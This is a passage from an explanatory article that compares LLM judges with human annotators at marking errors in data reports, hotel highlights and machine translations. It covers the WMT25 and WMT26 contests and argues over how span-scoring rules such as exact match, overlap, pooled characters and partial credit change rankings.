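| Incorrect | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 | 2 |

On the data reports, the models and the crowdworkers were about equally accurate. Roughly half of their marks were fully correct, and about a quarter were wrong. The crowdworkers had passed a test that most applicants failed, so careless recruitment can't explain their errors.

Some of the models' mistakes came from being too strict, such as marking a rounded number as misleading or treating leftover web formatting in a news article as propaganda. Clearer guidelines might prevent these. Other mistakes were more basic. One model listed wind-speed data as missing although it was there, and GPT-4o sometimes marked a correct statement as an error and then gave an explanation of why it was correct. DeepSeek-R1 marked a headline as a false choice because it reported a police chief's claim and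 then department rules that implied otherwise, but this is only a disagreement.

Of the reasoning models' marks, 56% were judged correct, compared with 43% for the ordinary models. Almost all of the advantage came from the data reports, where 33 of the reasoning models' 54 marks were correct, against 19 of 54 for the ordinary models. On propaganda the totals were 28 and 27. Extra reasoning may help most when there is a source to check against. But the reasoning models varied widely on propaganda, from 6 correct marks out of 18 for DeepSeek-R1 to 15 out of 18 for o3-mini.

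Several features of the check limit what one can conclude from it:

- With 108 marks in each column, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the difference between 52 and 49 means nothing.
- The researchers sampled evenly across categories. A rare fault such as repetition therefore counted as much as a common one, and the percentages don't show how accurate an average mark was.
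- Only one researcher judged each mark, although they discussed unclear cases. Four of the seven had also marked the 12 shared reports, where the average F1 between researchers was just 0.44. Judging a finished mark is easier than finding an error, but a second reader would probably have changed some verdicts.
- The crowdworkers' marks came in a later round, so the researchers probably knew that they were human. Only the models had supplied reasons, and a plausible reason may have made a doubtful mark look better.
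- The check doesn't measure recall, since nobody counted the errors that the models and crowdworkers both missed.

None of these limits makes it likely that the crowdworkers' marks were a sound answer key.

If the models and the crowdworkers are about equally accurate, the models' lower cost is a strong argument for using them. Marking 1,000 reports cost $500 with crowdworkers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. Crowdworkers took 129 seconds per report, even though they didn't have to write reasons. Claude took 9 seconds, o3-mini took 22, and DeepSeek-R1, which ran on the researchers' own computers, took 228. But someone still has to remove the incorrect marks, which costs the same whether a model or a crowdworker made them.

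### How a poor reference distorts agreement

Suppose a batch of reports contains 10 errors. A crowdworker makes 10 marks, of which 5 are right. Another annotator is scored against that crowdworker. If the two find errors independently and never make the same mistake, the average results are:

| Annotator scored against the crowdworker | Marks made | Marks that are right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
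|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second, equally good crowdworker | 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A cautious model that is never wrong | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| A perfect annotator | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The perfect annotator scores only 0.50, because half of the marks in the reference are wrong and half of the real errors are missing from it. The cautious model scores hardly better than the second crowdworker, even though all of the model's marks are correct and half of the crowdworker's are wrong. A model could reach "human agreement" here even if half of its marks were false.

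The real results have the same problem. On propaganda, o3-mini's strict precision against the experts was 0.15, but the researchers judged 15 of its 18 sampled marks correct. Part of that gap comes from the even sampling, and part may come from generous verdicts, since the researchers considered themselves qualified to reread human marks only on the data reports. On those reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the crowdworkers much better than Llama did, but the researchers judged 7 of 18 marks correct for each. They judged 11 correct for DeepSeek-R1, whose agreement fell between the other two. Samples of 18 are too small to rank the models, but they also don't confirm that the agreement scores rank them correctly.

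Agreement with a poor reference is still somewhat informative, because a model that marked text at random would score lower. But it does not show what share of the model's marks are correct. To estimate that share, a competent person has to check a sample of the marks.

### Hotel highlights

Three of the same researchers, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), had a worse experience with crowdworkers. *Real-World Summarization* studied "highlights", the short promotional sentences that a language model writes from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. Annotators compared each highlight with its description and marked anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Flattery such as "a local gem" didn't count as an error.

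The researchers hired 124 crowdworkers to mark 496 highlights, with two people marking each one. They ran three pilot studies, offered a bonus for careful work and spent almost £800. Each crowdworker also received two highlights with obvious errors as attention checks. In one, a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed both checks.

Experts at trivago reread 60 of the marks and found no error in 32. This is close to the result for the data reports, which came from a different task and different crowdworkers. The experts thought guests might complain about 13 of the 60 and rated only 2 as more serious than that.

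The researchers compared the two sets of human marks with those of GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3. The table shows lenient F1, with two figures where a model had a separate score against each set:

| Comparison | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o and human | 0.19, 0.26 | 0.27, 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 and human | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.20, 0.23 |

Schmidtová and colleagues' conclusion that no model reached the human level is true only for the longer descriptions. For the shorter ones, GPT-4o matched the human score, even though it made 298 marks and the two sets of crowdworkers made 144 and 161.

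The crowdworkers agreed with each other more on the longer descriptions, but the experts found that false marks were a bigger problem there. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error. When two people do this with the same fact, their agreement rises even though both are wrong. Something similar might explain why the crowdworkers in the earlier study marked three times as much as o3-mini on the phone reports, which came from long lists of specifications.

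The models differed mainly in how much they marked. GPT-4o marked far too much, often for nonsensical reasons. o3-mini marked very little, but what it marked was accurate. Gemma 3 had the most human-like mix of errors, though it marked too few uncheckable claims. Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed the attention check that most of the crowdworkers failed, so they could catch a glaring error even if they missed subtle ones.

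Simple methods did much better when compared with more reliable human judgments. For another 120 highlights, about 20 people, not counting those who failed an attention check, judged whether each one contained an error. The share of a highlight's words that also appear in the description had a correlation of 0.63 with the share of people who saw no error. The same measure had a correlation of only 0.17 with the marks of two crowdworkers. Two people can give only three results (neither, one or both saw an error), which makes a high correlation harder to reach. Noise in the crowdworkers' marks would also lower the correlation, however good the method was.

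The researchers also tried to make the models less strict by telling them to be more lenient and showing them an example of a correct highlight, but the models then marked more errors than before. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear which caused the increase. Anyone who adjusts a model judge this way should count its marks before and after.

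## The 2025 contest in locating translation errors

Like a report written from data, a translation can be checked against its source. Translation also has the longest record of span annotation, largely because of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Each year developers enter their translation systems in a WMT contest, people grade the output, and WMT publishes the grades. A second contest then tests programs that try to reproduce the human judgments.

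*Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) traces the scoring of marked spans at WMT back to 2019. According to *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), professional annotators' marks became the standard reference in 2021, and WMT first held a task devoted to error spans in 2023.

### MQM and ESA

Most of these marks follow one of two schemes. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each error, gives it a category such as fluency or punctuation, and rates it minor or major. A formula then turns the marks into a score, usually by subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. A translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7.

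Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator also marks each error and rates it minor or major, but doesn't name a category. The annotator then gives the whole translation a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". The score is a separate judgment, so it doesn't have to follow from the number of marks.

In both schemes, each mark stands for one error. The severity rating does not depend on the mark's length, so a single wrong digit in a dose of medicine can be a major error and a long, clumsy sentence a minor one.

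ESA annotators tend to mark fewer errors than MQM annotators, so a program looks worse when ESA marks are the reference. Perrella and colleagues found that the average precision of the 2025 entries and baselines was 21.6% against MQM marks and 10.2% against ESA marks. WMT used the two schemes for different languages, which may explain some of the difference.

### The task and the entries

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, WMT25, which covered 16 language pairs. Software chose source passages that were likely to be hard to translate, many of them paragraphs rather than single sentences, and about 20 systems translated them into each language. Annotators marked the translations twice using ESA for 14 of the language pairs, and once using MQM for the other two, English to Korean and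 Japanese to Chinese.

Each entry had to give the start and end of every error and rate it minor or major. For each language pair, the organisers pooled all the characters and calculated F1 from the overlap between the entry's marks and the first set of human marks. A character marked in both but with different severities earned half credit. The organisers then averaged the F1 scores over the language pairs.

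All three participating teams used large language models. Google's entry, GemSpanEval, was a version of the open model Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained it further on public human annotations to list the wrong words with their severities and categories. Because a quoted word may occur several times in a passage, they also taught the model to add neighbouring words, one at a time, until the quotation matched only one place. In Chinese and Japanese, it added single characters instead.

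The AIP team, from Samsung and Sungkyunkwan University, solved the same problem without any training. In *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 copy out the translation and put numbered tags around each error. The tags show the location, so the model doesn't have to count characters or find a unique quotation. An empty pair of tags shows where the translator left something out, which an ordinary span can't do. The team included a few worked examples in the prompt and told the model to mark only errors it was confident about, and only the smallest piece of text responsible for each.

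The third entry, AutoLQA, was a version of GPT-4o-mini that the translation company Phrase had trained on its own data. As a baseline, the organisers ran xCOMET, a model built specifically to mark translation errors and score translations. They gave xCOMET a human translation of each passage, where one existed, for comparison.

Average F1 was 13.5% for GemSpanEval, 11.6% for AIP and 9.1% for AutoLQA. Two of the three new entries did worse than the baseline, the larger version of xCOMET, which scored 12.6%.

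### The second human's score

To show what a person could achieve, Lavie and colleagues scored the second set of human marks against the first. They give the average as 47.5%, more than three times GemSpanEval's. But that average doesn't match their own results for the individual language pairs:

| Language pair | Second human, F1 (%) | GemSpanEval | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Maasai | 93.4 | 35.4 | 28.3 |
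| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.0 | 20.6 | 4.6 |
| English to Serbian | 60.0 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 57.4 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 38.2 | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 36.9 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Czech to German | 35.0 | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| English to Estonian | 33.1 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| English to Italian | 30.6 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 28.3 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| English to Russian | 26.4 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
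| English to Czech | 18.2 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| English to Chinese | 12.3 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| English to Japanese | 12.0 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Mean of these 14 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 11.7 |

The mean of the human scores is 40.0% and the median is 34.0%. Counting the two language pairs without a second annotation as 100% each and dividing the total by 16 gives exactly the published average of 47.5%. The same calculation reproduces the published human averages for precision, recall and a second version of F1. The software seems to have compared the only available annotation with itself and recorded a perfect match, although according to a note under the results, the average leaves those two pairs out.

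Even the corrected mean depends heavily on four languages. Many translations into Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri failed completely, because they were nonsense or in the wrong language, dialect or alphabet. Annotators often marked such a passage as wrong from beginning to end. Two people who both mark a whole 400-character paragraph agree on 400 characters, whereas ten shared marks on single words might cover only 60.

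On the other ten language pairs, the second human averaged 27.1%, AIP 11.1% and GemSpanEval 10.1%. The human score is still more than twice that of either model, but the gap is far smaller than in the published averages. The second human led AIP by only two points in Japanese and three and a half in Chinese, and all of these scores are very low.

The same person may also sometimes have made both sets of human marks. Perrella and colleagues warn that nothing ruled this out. Someone who marks the same translation twice will probably agree with themselves more than with a colleague, so the human scores may be too high even in the ordinary languages.

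The models did have a real weakness with complete failures. In a separate test, Lavie and colleagues checked how well each program's quality scores could pick out the translations that the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They gave every program the cutoff that produced its best F1:

| Annotator or program | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98% | 86% | 78% |
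| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 74% | 39% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 73% | 61% |
| Program that saw only the English source | 76% | 8% | 18% |

In Arabic, Claude 4 did hardly better than a program that flags every translation. Such a program would get an F1 of 76% if about 61% of the translations were this bad, so the high Arabic scores mostly reflect how common the failure was. In Serbian, however, both models caught many of the failures. A developer who knows that translation systems sometimes use the wrong alphabet could also check for that directly, without using a model to judge quality.

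### Good rankings from badly placed errors

In the same contest, models looked much better at ranking whole translation systems. Given two systems, GPT-4.1 preferred the same one as the human annotators 85% of the time and Claude 4 did so 84% of the time, averaged over the 14 language pairs with a human reference translation. Neither model had special training or worked examples for this task.

Their judgments of single passages were much worse. When the programs compared translations of the same passage, GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators 49% of the time and Claude 4 only 35%. The measure allows for ties, so guessing would not give 50%. Simply counting the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation gave 55% agreement. A program given the translation but not the source matched GPT-4.1.

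A system's overall score is an average over many passages, so a model can be too harsh on one passage and too lenient on the next and still rank the systems correctly. A model can also get a passage's score right while marking the wrong text. Suppose a translation contains one major error, and a model misses it but marks a correct clause as a major error. The human's and the model's annotations both give an MQM score of −5, so they appear to agree perfectly, even though the model's F1 on spans is zero.

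Perrella and colleagues think this may explain why earlier research found that models matched or beat human annotators on scores. A company choosing between two translation systems could reasonably use GPT-4.1's scores. But an editor correcting a translation needs to know where the errors are, and good rankings are no evidence that a model can locate them.

### Four ways to count the same marks

Perrella and colleagues argue that some of the usual ways of scoring spans are unsuitable for this task. Their example is the translation "The quick brown fox jumps". A program marks "The quick" and "fox". The human has also marked "fox", and has made a second mark that overlaps "The quick" without matching it exactly. If that second mark is "quick", the scores are:

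| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: both ends must be the same | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any overlap: one shared character is enough | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooled characters | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Partial credit for each span | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Under exact match, "The quick" counts as a complete failure, although an editor would easily see what was meant. When Perrella and colleagues lengthened programs' marks by a few characters, exact-match scores fell almost to zero. Exact match is too strict for this task because people often disagree about where an error begins and ends.

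Giving full credit for any overlap has the opposite fault. In the same experiment, scores under this rule rose as the marks got longer, because a longer mark is more likely to overlap with something the human marked. A program could therefore raise its score by marking longer passages, and even without deliberate cheating, the rule favours programs that mark whole clauses over those that mark only the word that is wrong.

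WMT25 pooled characters, which gives long errors more weight than short ones. In the example, a program that found only "quick" would have a recall of 0.63, and one that found only "fox" would have 0.38, although each found one of the two errors. The imbalance can be much larger in real texts, where one paragraph in the wrong dialect may contain more characters than fifty wrong words. This conflicts with MQM and ESA, where annotators indicate an error's importance by its severity, not its length.

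Perrella and colleagues recommend a measure that first pairs the program's marks with the human's, giving each mark at most one partner and choosing the pairs that produce the highest F1. It then calculates precision and recall for each pair from the characters the two marks share. In the example, "The quick" has a precision of 5/9 and "fox" has a precision of 1, so the average is 0.78. Marks without a partner count as zero. Every mark has equal weight, so finding only "quick" and finding only "fox" both give a recall of 0.50.

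This is close to the method Kasner and colleagues used for reports and propaganda, but Perrella and colleagues also specify how to combine the results from many texts. One way is to calculate F1 for each text and average the results. However, this rewards a program for marking nothing, because it gets an F1 of 1 on every translation that has no marked errors. Such translations make up 19% to 77% of each MQM collection that Perrella and colleagues examined.

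Suppose 60 of 100 translations are clean. A program that never marks anything scores 0.60. A second program marks nothing in 30 of the clean translations, wrongly marks something in the other 30, and averages 0.40 on the 40 faulty ones. It scores (30 + 16)/100 = 0.46, although only the second program finds any errors. The blank paragraphs in the slop study raised the copy-editors' agreement in the same way.

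Perrella and colleagues confirmed the effect by deleting programs' marks at random. The more marks they deleted, the better the programs scored when they averaged F1 by text. Scores rose further when they removed the mark from every text in which a program had made only one. When they averaged over all the marks in the collection, deleting marks lowered the score, as it should.

In WMT25's own results, averaging by text raises AIP's F1 for English to Japanese from 10.1% to 44.8%, and the second human's from 12.0% to 64.3%. AIP's overall average rises from 11.6% to 30.3% and overtakes GemSpanEval's, which stays at 13.5%.

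### A new order of merit

Perrella and colleagues rescored the entries on the two language pairs with MQM marks and added four general models that worked from a prompt alone. The table shows eight of the 13 programs, and its last three columns give each one's rank among all 13 under three rules.

| Program | Precision / recall (%) | F1 (%) | Place, partial credit | Place, WMT25 rule | Place, partial credit averaged by text |
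|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 17.4 / 31.5 | 22.4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| GemSpanEval, without reference translations | 16.3 / 28.6 | 20.6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.5 / 18.6 | 19.9 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| GemSpanEval | 16.6 / 25.3 | 19.8 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| xCOMET, larger version | 16.4 / 21.4 | 18.3 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| AIP, second entry | 37.3 / 12.0 | 18.2 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| AIP, main entry | 35.2 / 10.3 | 15.9 | 10 | 13 | 2 |
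| AutoLQA, GPT-4.1 version | 24.4 / 5.8 | 9.3 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

The last row shows most clearly how much rank can depend on the scoring rule. The same set of marks comes first under one rule and last under another, because this version of AutoLQA found fewer than 6% of the errors and usually marked nothing. AIP's second entry gains six places when short marks count as much as long ones, as expected for a program instructed to mark as little text as possible.

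Qwen3, an open general model with no special training for the task, came first under both the WMT25 rule and partial credit. But its lead is small and the test covers only two language pairs, so the order near the top could easily change with other languages. A more dependable result is that no program had an F1 above 23% under the recommended measure. The WMT25 scoring rule therefore does not fully explain the low scores.

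The new figures also indicate that the WMT25 table probably has precision and recall swapped. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that AIP had high recall and low precision while most other programs seemed cautious, because AIP's prompt emphasised precision. Perrella and colleagues' figures for AIP show high precision and low recall.

The Arabic results support this. Annotators marked many whole passages as wrong, so almost any mark a program made in those passages would have overlapped with a human's. Yet the table gives AIP a precision of 2.5% and a recall of 30.4%. The two figures make sense if they are swapped, because AIP marked only a few words in passages that were wrong throughout.

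Results for xCOMET fit the same explanation. *In the Blind* (2026) examined 542 documents from WMT25 and found that xCOMET located 45.8% of the human marks, but only 19.8% of its own marks fell on a human mark. xCOMET therefore marks too much, with higher recall than precision, whereas the WMT25 table shows the reverse. Swapping precision and recall leaves F1 unchanged, so the contest's ranking stands. But anyone using the original table to choose a program that avoids false alarms would draw the wrong conclusion.

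### Objections to partial credit

When every mark has equal weight, a paragraph in the wrong dialect counts the same as a misplaced comma. Perrella and colleagues left it to others to add a weight for severity. One-to-one pairing also penalises a program for dividing an error differently from the human. If a human marks a 40-character clause and the program marks the same clause as two halves, only one half can be paired with the human's mark. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.50, although both marked exactly the same text. The score would be 1 if characters were pooled.

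The new measure also would not have removed the problem with Maasai. When most marks in a language cover whole passages, two people will agree closely under any of these rules, and that language will still raise the average across all languages.

Researchers haven't settled on one scoring rule. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a comparison of model judges for translation, follows the recommendation to average over all marks rather than by text, but still gives full credit for a single shared character. The choice of rule can also affect which changes developers consider improvements. In *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), widening the marks made by a system that finds errors in Arabic dialect translations raised its score by 0.0090 under the contest's official scoring, which partly depends on shared characters, and by 0.0019 under partial credit. The wider marks covered more of the text that people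 had marked but were less precise.

### People and models under the same rule

For a fairer comparison with people, Perrella and colleagues used older MQM collections in which three different annotators had marked each translation. One set of marks served as the reference, and they scored the other two sets and four models against it with partial credit:

| Annotator | English to German, 2022 | English to Chinese, 2022 | English to German, 2023 | Chinese to English, 2023 |
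|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 43.6% | 27.5% | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| Human 2 | 41.3% | 30.0% | 38.2% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 26.5% | 32.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.4% | 29.9% | 30.8% | 39.8% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 27.1% | 24.6% | 27.9% | 35.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.9% | 20.1% | 24.9% | 34.0% |

Annotators beat the best model by four to twelve points in German and were about level with the best models in the two pairs with Chinese. This human lead is much smaller than the one WMT25 reported, and the evidence for it is better because different people certainly made the marks. However, these collections had been public for years when the models were built, so some of the models may have seen the answers in training.

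The human scores are also low. Two professionals who mark the same translation under the same scheme reach an F1 of only 28% to 44%. Part of the reason is that people overlook errors, as the experts who marked propaganda did. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review and correct earlier marks, which could be their own, a colleague's or a program's. The marks improved, mostly because the second pass found errors the first had missed. Some of the models' supposed false alarms are therefore probably real errors.

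Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 date from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Almaghout and colleagues published another comparison of people and models in October 2026.

### The 2026 contest

WMT changed its scoring for the next contest, whose results it presented in Budapest in October 2026. Its rules for the span task (WMT, 2026) adopted Perrella and colleagues' partial credit, averaged over all marks, and added the missing weights for severity. A major error counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25, so a program loses four times as much credit for missing a mistranslated fact as for missing an awkward phrase. A program that finds an error but gets its severity wrong earns part of the credit.

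The contest also grew to 21 language pairs. According to WMT, annotators used a new version of ESA that shows three systems' translations of a passage side by side. One system's error may be easier to notice when another system got the same phrase right. Programs could report missing content in a separate field as none, minor or major. The planned baselines were xCOMET and current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

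In a new task, systems only had to decide whether a passage was free of errors. A translation company could use these decisions to publish the clean passages and send the rest to an editor. *Pterodactyl* (Garland, 2026) describes an entry designed to do this and predict quality scores with very few resources.

The task is simpler than marking spans, but not necessarily easier. Entries to the span task were also entered in this one automatically. A passage with no marks counted as error-free, and a single mark of any kind failed it. A program that wrongly marks 5% of correct sentences would pass 60% of clean ten-sentence passages if its mistakes were independent. Programs that mark too much should therefore do poorly. For a translation company, the useful measure is the share of passages a program passes that are actually error-free.

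Human annotations may not be a reliable reference for this task either. In Almaghout and colleagues' data from an earlier WMT contest, the F1 score between two human annotations was only 0.10 for identifying translations with no errors.

The conference programme, *WMT26*, lists the organisers' overview of the results as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That conclusion fits the 2025 results, in which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma finished close to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This helps companies that can't send confidential documents to an outside provider, because they can run compact models on their own computers. But competing with larger models is a modest achievement if those models still miss most of the errors, as they did in 2025.

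## Models against human annotators in translation, 2026

The WMT25 results came from three teams' entries, and a few languages distorted the human average. In October 2026 Almaghout and colleagues, who work at Apple, published a broader comparison, in which they scored people and four general models by the same rules on three collections of translations:

| Collection | Language pairs | Scheme | Human annotations of each translation |
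|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23, public since 2023 | 2 | MQM | 3 |
| Web pages, never released | 70 | MQM | 2 |
| WMT25 | 14 | ESA | 2 |

Most of the passages are several paragraphs long. A contractor made sure that two different people marked each passage from the web pages, but nobody can guarantee this for WMT25.

The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three that anyone can download: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Each received an adapted version of the annotators' guidelines. The researchers left out worked examples because examples had not improved agreement.

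### Putting the model in a person's place

To compare scores, the researchers replaced one human annotator at a time with the model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. For example, if A, B and C all scored the same translations, the human result is the alpha for their scores. The model's result is the average of the three alphas calculated with the model in place of A, B or C. If that average is at least as high as the human alpha, replacing a person with the model did not, on average, make the group less consistent.

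With three annotators, this comparison slightly favors the model because two people remain in every group. A model whose scores were unrelated to anyone else's would still get roughly a third of the human alpha. The web pages and WMT25 have only two annotations each, so the model is always compared with one person there.

On WMT23, Gemini matched the human alpha for Chinese-to-English translation. In every other case the human alpha was higher, and all the alphas were well below the 0.667 cutoff.

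### Overlap between the marks

For marked spans, the researchers calculated F1 for each pair of annotators and averaged the results. These are the scores for shared characters:

| Collection | Two humans | Gemini | gpt-oss | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT25 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| WMT23 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Web pages | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

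The models reached about 40% of the human score on WMT25, but 63% to 91% on WMT23. Almaghout and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the WMT23 annotations in training, while the WMT25 annotations probably came out too late for that.

No model can have seen the annotations of the web pages, yet the models still reached 57% to 89% of the human score there, which suggests that this explanation is not the main reason for the difference. A likelier reason is that annotators marked the failed translations in WMT25 from beginning to end, which raised the human score, as it did in the contest's own results. When a single shared character counts as a match, the gap on WMT25 is much smaller. Two humans then score 0.45, and a model and a human score 0.30 or 0.31.

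### The errors that models miss

The next table gives F1 on WMT23 for some common kinds of error. Two marked errors match if they share at least one character and have the same category or severity.

| Kind of error | Two humans | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Major (any category) | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor (any category) | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
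| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 |
| Spelling | 0.14 | 0.01–0.06 |

The models came close to the human level on mistranslations and major errors. On minor errors, the best model scored half as high as the human annotators, and on punctuation the models hardly agreed with people.

The MQM formula deducts only 0.1 for punctuation, so missing a comma does little harm to a model's overall score, but other minor errors matter more. Good translation systems now make few major errors, so minor ones increasingly decide which system is better.

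The models did even worse on rare categories. On WMT23, all four scored zero for text left untranslated. On the web pages, two people agreed moderately well about wrongly formatted dates (0.25), currencies (0.23) and times (0.22), while no model scored above 0.13 for any of these. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that such errors are rare in the models' training data. The models may also have marked some of the right words but assigned them to a different category, which these scores would count as a miss. People barely agreed with each other in several rare categories either, with a human F1 on WMT23 of 0.01 for inconsistent use of a term.

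A test of grammar also suggests that models are lenient towards small faults. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) asked more than 50 models whether single sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The best model's answers correlated at only 0.36 with the correct ones, and the models erred mostly by accepting faulty sentences. Linguists had picked the sentences that current models found hardest, so the result exaggerates how often a model would miss an error in ordinary text.

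DeepSeek-V3.1 had the opposite problem: it marked something in almost every passage. As a result, its F1 for recognising error-free translations was 0.05 on WMT25 and zero on the other two collections. *Beyond Prompts* reports the same tendency in its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, which made about 12 marks per passage, compared with about 5 by a professional linguist.

### Egyptian Arabic

Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing and the news, and regional varieties such as Egyptian Arabic in everyday life. The regional varieties differ from the standard in vocabulary and grammar, so a company that orders a translation into Egyptian Arabic can't use one in Modern Standard Arabic, even if it is accurate.

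Almaghout and colleagues estimated that 60% of the WMT25 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Annotators had to give text in the wrong language a score of zero and mark a single span, so the researchers counted the translations annotated that way. They also read a sample.

The two sets of human scores had an alpha above 0.90 in every type of text, by far the highest in the study. The alphas between models and humans were negative, meaning they disagreed more than chance would predict. This happened because the models gave high scores to accurate standard Arabic translations that people had given zero.

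The prompt gave the models the same rule as the annotators, which was to pay particular attention to the language variant and, if it was wrong, to "mark it fully and assign it 0". But the rating scale in the same prompt describes only meaning and naturalness, and it reserves scores of 0 to 5 for nonsense or unrelated text. An accurate translation in standard Arabic fits the top of that scale. The scores don't show whether the models recognised the variant but followed the scale, or didn't notice the variant at all. Asking the models to name the variant before scoring would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

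An invented example shows how one fault can produce both extremes of alpha. Suppose two people give 60 of 100 translations zero for being in the wrong variety. For the other 40, one person always gives 90 and the other always gives 75. Their alpha is 0.97, although they score all 40 differently. A model that gives all 100 translations 90 has an alpha of −0.42 with the first person, although it matches that person exactly on the 40. The Egyptian figures therefore show that people noticed the wrong variety and models didn't penalise it, but they are very weak evidence of how well either judged the other translations.

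Maasai probably shows the reverse effect. The two human annotations of Maasai had almost identical marks in the WMT25 results, yet Almaghout and colleagues found very low agreement on scores. If nearly every translation fails, the scores are almost all close to zero, and alpha depends on the few small differences that remain.

Translation systems make the same mistake as the judges, which makes the mistake more dangerous. *LQM* (2026), a study of errors in Arabic translation, found that models asked for a dialect often default to the standard language or mix dialects. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) reports separate ratings for accuracy and dialect on 100 Egyptian translations from each of four models. One model, EuroLLM-9B, scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy but 36.4 for dialect. A developer using a judge that considers only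 accuracy would have thought this model almost as good as the others.

A more specific instruction may help. Jon and colleagues told GPT-5-nano that half of the 100 points were for the dialect, and its average scores for the four systems tracked the human ones. Four systems are far too few to show that the instruction works, especially when one is obviously worse than the rest. But a rule that sets aside points for dialect is easier to follow than an exception that contradicts the rest of the scale.

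### When models agree better than people

Almaghout and colleagues counted the cases in which replacing a person with a model made a statistically significant difference to alpha. In each cell, the first number is how often the model's alpha was higher than the human one, and the second is how often it was lower:

| Collection | Cases | Gemini | gpt-oss | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
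| Web pages, from English | 19 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 16 | 1 / 4 |
| Web pages, into English | 19 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 8 |
| Web pages, no English | 32 | 20 / 2 | 19 / 4 | 3 / 21 | 9 / 6 |
| WMT25, by language pair and type of text | 44 | 8 / 20 | 3 / 32 | 3 / 28 | 6 / 23 |

On the web pages, Gemini beat human agreement in 25 language pairs and fell short in 7. This is weaker evidence for using it in place of a second annotator than it first appears, because 20 of the 25 are pairs without English, such as German to Japanese, where people agreed least.

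A model can easily beat human agreement when it is that low. Suppose two annotators' scores correlate at 0.20, and the disagreement is all random error. Each person's scores then correlate with the translations' real quality at √0.20, or about 0.45. A model whose scores correlate with real quality at 0.50 will correlate with each person's at 0.50 × 0.45, or about 0.22, which is higher than 0.20. This model would be a slightly better judge than either person, but its scores would explain only a quarter of the variance in quality.

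Even that modest conclusion holds only if the annotators' disagreement is random. If one annotator was careless or misread the guidelines, a model can raise the average just by agreeing with the other.

Gemini has neither a win nor a loss in 38 of the 70 language pairs, but these results are not necessarily ties. Most pairs had only 100 or 200 passages, and Almaghout and colleagues point out that they tested for a difference and did not test whether the two levels of agreement were equal.

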